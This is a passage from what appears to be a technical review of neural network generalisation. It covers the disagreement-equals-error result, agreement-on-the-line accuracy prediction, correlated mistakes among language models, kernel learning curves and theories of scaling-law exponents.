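With more competing features, the results depended on the architecture. In one task, five easy parities each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and a harder one always did. If the easy parities' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, fully connected networks and transformers both fitted the training data, but they mostly failed to use the hard parity when it had ten or more bits. When Paren instead gave them new examples at every step, the fully connected networks improved, while the transformers often got worse.

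The transformers' problem was slow training. On a single error-free parity of 18 bits, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps reached 75.7% test accuracy when trained on 8,000 examples but 50.1% when trained on 80,000. It hadn't fitted the larger training set either. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100%. For a parity of 22 bits, however, the transformer fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, even with ten times as many steps.

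The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and were trained with different learning rates and regularisation. But it shows that a network given extra data can still fail to switch to a more predictive feature if training stops too soon.

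## Can accuracy on new data be predicted from what networks have learned?

Researchers found the failures described in the previous section by testing networks on labelled images. Once a network is in use, labels for new data are often expensive or arrive too late, so developers want to predict its error without them. They can compare the answers of several networks, calculate the error from a kernel and the structure of the task, or extrapolate from how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow.

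### Disagreement between two networks

Two networks that each misclassify 10% of images could disagree on as few as 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, or as many as 20%, if they never err on the same image. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. They trained ResNet18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks that differed only in their initial weights misclassified 33.7% of the test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. When the networks saw the same images in different orders, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

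The Generalisation Disagreement Equality states that the two rates are equal when averaged over training runs:

P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) = P(h(x) ≠ y),

where h and h′ are two independently trained networks and y is the correct label. The left-hand side requires no labels.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate if the ensemble of all such networks is calibrated, which means that its vote shares match how often each class is correct. For example, there might be two classes, A and B, and a set of images for which 90% of networks vote for A. Two random networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct for 90% of these images, and a random network gets 10% of those wrong. B is correct for the other 10%, and a random network gets 90% of those wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9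 = 0.18. The same calculation works for any vote share, so the two rates are also equal overall.

If A were correct for only 70% of these images, the error would rise to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, while the disagreement would still be 0.18. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) therefore calls the argument circular. Developers need labels to check that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and with labels they could measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and worse still on images from another source. The proposed calibration measures don't explain why the test error still rose almost linearly with the disagreement.

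### Deriving the equality from features

The example of cars and cats suggests why the disagreement rate might match the error rate. Single-view images, which show only one feature of their class, make up 20% of all images, and each network misclassifies half of them, so its error rate is 10%. Two networks disagree on a single-view image when exactly one of them has learned its feature. This also happens half the time, so they disagree on 10% of all images. But if nine networks in ten learned the same feature of each class, each network would still misclassify 10% of all images, while two networks would disagree on only 3.6%, because networks trained from different seeds would usually make the same mistakes.

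In 2023, Jiang and colleagues derived a more general version from their model of common and rare features, without assuming calibration. There are two classes, and a network that has learned none of an image's features guesses between them. When both networks guess, they give the same answer 90% of the time if they share any feature, and 50% otherwise. If each network learns 7 of 20 common features and 3 of 180 rare ones, as in the earlier illustration, and 70% of the images are easy, the formulas give the following rates.

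| | Easy images | Hard images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network has learned at least one of the image's features | 91.7% | 15.8% | 68.9% |
| Error | 4.2% | 42.1% | 15.5% |
| Disagreement | 7.7% | 21.0% | 11.7% |

Networks disagree more often than they err on easy images and less often on hard ones, and the two deviations partly cancel. Real networks show a similar pattern, with disagreement higher than the error on some images and lower on others.

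The result depends heavily on the assumed 90%. If the guesses were independent, the overall disagreement would be 20.2%. The rates would match exactly if networks that share features guessed alike about 72% of the time. The model therefore relies on an assumption about how networks guess instead of one about calibration.

However, Jiang and colleagues tested some of its predictions only after deriving it. One was that merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into broader ones would leave the gap between agreement and accuracy unchanged, because merging doesn't alter the balance of common and rare features. The gap was 5 percentage points with ten classes and 4 to 5 points with five, three or two.

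The other prediction was that changing which images are in the dataset could break the equality. Jiang and colleagues sorted the images into five groups by how blue they were, then trained and tested networks within each group. The gap ranged from 5 to 10 points, but the model did not predict the size of the gap for each group. They suggested that the least blue images have a larger number of rare features because they look more varied, but the largest gap was in the middle group.

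### Agreement when the data change

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed a method for data from a new source that doesn't require disagreement to equal error. Researchers had already found that when they plot many networks' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Both axes use the probit scale, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement between pairs of networks lies on nearly the same one. Developers can draw the agreement line without labels for the new data and use it to predict a network's accuracy on that data from its known accuracy on the original data.

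CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of images that imitates the original CIFAR-10 test set. The agreement line between the two has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a probit value of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

| New data | Average error of the method (points) | Average error if disagreement is taken as the error rate (points) |
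|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2, new images for ImageNet | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Photographs from other wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 5.5 | 6.8 |

On the wildlife photographs and tissue slides, neither accuracy nor agreement between networks showed a clear linear relationship between the original and new data. Developers can check agreement without labels, so they can tell in advance that the method is unreliable there. To use the method, they need several networks, labelled examples from the original source and unlabelled examples from the new one.

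The explanation must involve something particular to neural networks, because with other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement often lay on a different line from accuracy. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts when the features are random and stay fixed. No one has yet derived the matching lines from the features that networks learn.

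*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 29 changes of data, many of them rarely covered in earlier work. It measured how well the predictions ranked networks by their true accuracy on each one, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that worse networks tended to be ranked higher. The correlation was 0.99 for artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.97 for household objects photographed from unusual angles. It was much lower in three tests on the group that a spurious feature misleads, at 0.47 on Waterbirds, 0.16 on the faces with blond or dark hair, and −0.53 on chest X-rays. On the tissue slides it was −0.64.

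Networks that all rely on the same spurious feature make the same mistakes, so they can confidently agree on a wrong answer. In a further test, Yu and colleagues split a dataset by category, which creates subgroups without a strong spurious feature, and the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.92.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that networks that are more accurate on the original data can be less accurate on the new data when the training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant input features.

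### Do language models disagree when they are wrong?

Fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained weights and may change their features very little, so they tend to share mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) finds that the source of randomness matters much more for fine-tuned models than for networks trained from scratch. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT language models to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested them on questions about Reddit posts. Accuracy predicted from the models' agreement was off by 3.5% on average when each run started with a different random output layer, and by 9.6% when only the order of the data differed. Models that differed only in data order agreed too often on the new questions, which made the predicted accuracy too high.

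Separately trained language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and do so more often when both are more accurate. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. If two models were wrong on the same 20% of questions and chose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, they would disagree on only 2.6% of all questions.

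Agreement between models predicts accuracy better when their mistakes are scattered. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four models that can process images read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and setting, a model's agreement with the most common answer was almost perfectly correlated with its accuracy (0.998). Agreement would be misleading on one chart, where every symbol pointed right, because the models were biased towards answering "right" and would have agreed for that reason.

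Disagreement between copies of a single model is even less useful for predicting accuracy than disagreement between separately trained models, because the copies come from the same training run. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of small language models stored at different numerical precision. It scores how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). On questions from a new subject, a 600-million-parameter model's confidence scored 0.643, and adding the copies' disagreement raised the score only to 0.648.

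Developers also cannot rely on a result from one new source to predict the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) follows language models through fine-tuning and compares their scores on several shifted test sets, after controlling for their scores on familiar data. The correlation between two test sets was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its sign could differ between models.

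### Learning curves from a kernel

For networks with fixed features, theory can predict the error at every dataset size without training anything. It requires the eigenvalues λ_i of the kernel, which measure how strongly the kernel represents each of its eigenfunctions, and the coefficients v_i with which the eigenfunctions add up to the correct answer. Several groups derived equivalent equations around 2020. Without noise in the answers or a penalty on complicated solutions, the average squared error after n examples is approximately

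n / (n − Σ L_i²) × Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i², with L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ).

L_i is the share of eigenfunction i that the kernel method learns, and κ is the value that makes these shares add up to n, the number of training examples. Each additional example therefore raises the total by one. The method learns a larger share of an eigenfunction when its eigenvalue is larger.

Suppose a kernel has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001. With 100 examples, κ is about 0.01, so the method learns 99% of each strong eigenfunction and 9% of each weak one. If the correct answer consists of strong eigenfunctions, the error is 0.01% of the answer's variance. If the correct answer consists of weak eigenfunctions, the error is 101%, slightly worse than always predicting zero. The error for weak eigenfunctions falls to 52% with 500 examples and 1% with 1,000. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model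 Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) calls the match between the task and the strong eigenfunctions task-model alignment.

Finding the eigenvalues for real images used to require a large numerical calculation. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a formula that uses only the covariance of the pixels. For a common class of kernels, the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials along the directions in which the images vary. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances along the directions it uses, times a constant that depends on its degree. If the variances along two directions are 0.5 and 0.1, and the constants are both 1, a quadratic pattern along the first direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5² = 0.25, so the kernel method learns it before a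 linear pattern along the second, whose eigenvalue is 0.1.

The predicted learning curves closely matched experiments on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For artificial targets, Karkada and colleagues could calculate the curve from the images alone. For real classification tasks, they also had to estimate the coefficients v_i from the true labels, so the method cannot predict the error on a task without labels.

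The same calculation usually overestimates the error of a network that learns its features, because it uses eigenvalues from before training, and feature learning strengthens the patterns that the task requires. In the example above, if training raised the eigenvalue of a relevant weak eigenfunction from 0.001 to 1, about 100 examples would be enough to learn it. For the cubic functions of one direction among 100 discussed earlier, the kernel estimate was roughly ten thousand times too high for a network that reuses its data. However, Petrini and colleagues found fully connected networks that did worse after learning features, so the kernel's error is not a guaranteed upper limit.

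The formula for kernels can still predict the order in which networks learn functions when their features change. Karkada and colleagues found this in fully connected networks, which learned Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images in the order the formula gives.

### Where do scaling exponents come from?

The loss of large networks typically falls towards a limit as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing time. If the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much data removes 21% of the loss above the limit. Developers usually measure the exponent on small training runs and extrapolate to larger ones, which they can do without a theory of features. Predicting the exponent before any training runs is harder, and Simon and colleagues list predicting these scaling laws among their ten open directions.

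*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the scaling exponent from how often each piece of knowledge is useful. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, that the k-th most common piece is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(1+α), and that the network learns the pieces in order of frequency. Once the network has learned K pieces, the remaining loss is proportional to K^−α. If the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to its number of weights, the exponent for network size is α. With D examples, the network learns only the pieces that occur often enough in the data, so K grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the exponent for data is α/(1+α). For α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for size and 0.33 for data.

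In an artificial task made of many parity problems, Michaud and colleagues could set how often each problem appeared. The networks learned each problem suddenly, but the average loss followed a smooth power law. No one has a reliable list of the pieces of knowledge in ordinary text or of their frequencies, so for language models the theory explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts the exponent.

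In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) study whether feature learning changes the exponent of the loss curve or only lowers the whole curve. In their solvable model, the loss with fixed features falls as t^−β, where t is the training time. If β is below 1, meaning the task suits the initial kernel poorly, feature learning raises the exponent to 2β/(1+β). With β = 0.2, the exponent becomes 0.33, so training a thousand times as long cuts the loss tenfold instead of fourfold. If β is 1 or more, the exponent stays the same. Experiments with small networks on artificial functions and images supported this distinction. To use the formula, developers need to know β, which depends on the initial kernel and the task.

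In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) come closest to predicting an exponent for language models from the data alone. They measure two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them as distance^−β, and the uncertainty about the next token, measured above its limit, falls with the length of the context as length^−γ. With D tokens of training text, random noise hides correlations smaller than about 1/√D, so a model can learn dependencies only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The loss above its limit should then fall as D^(−γ/(2β)).

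If β is 1 and γ is 0.4, training on a hundred times as much text extends the usable distance tenfold and reduces the gap between the loss and its limit by 60%. The formula uses no constants fitted to trained models' losses, and it matched the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues measured for GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models on simple stories and Wikipedia articles. It predicts the average loss on new text of the same kind, but two models with the same average loss could still rely on different features and differ in accuracy on text from another source.
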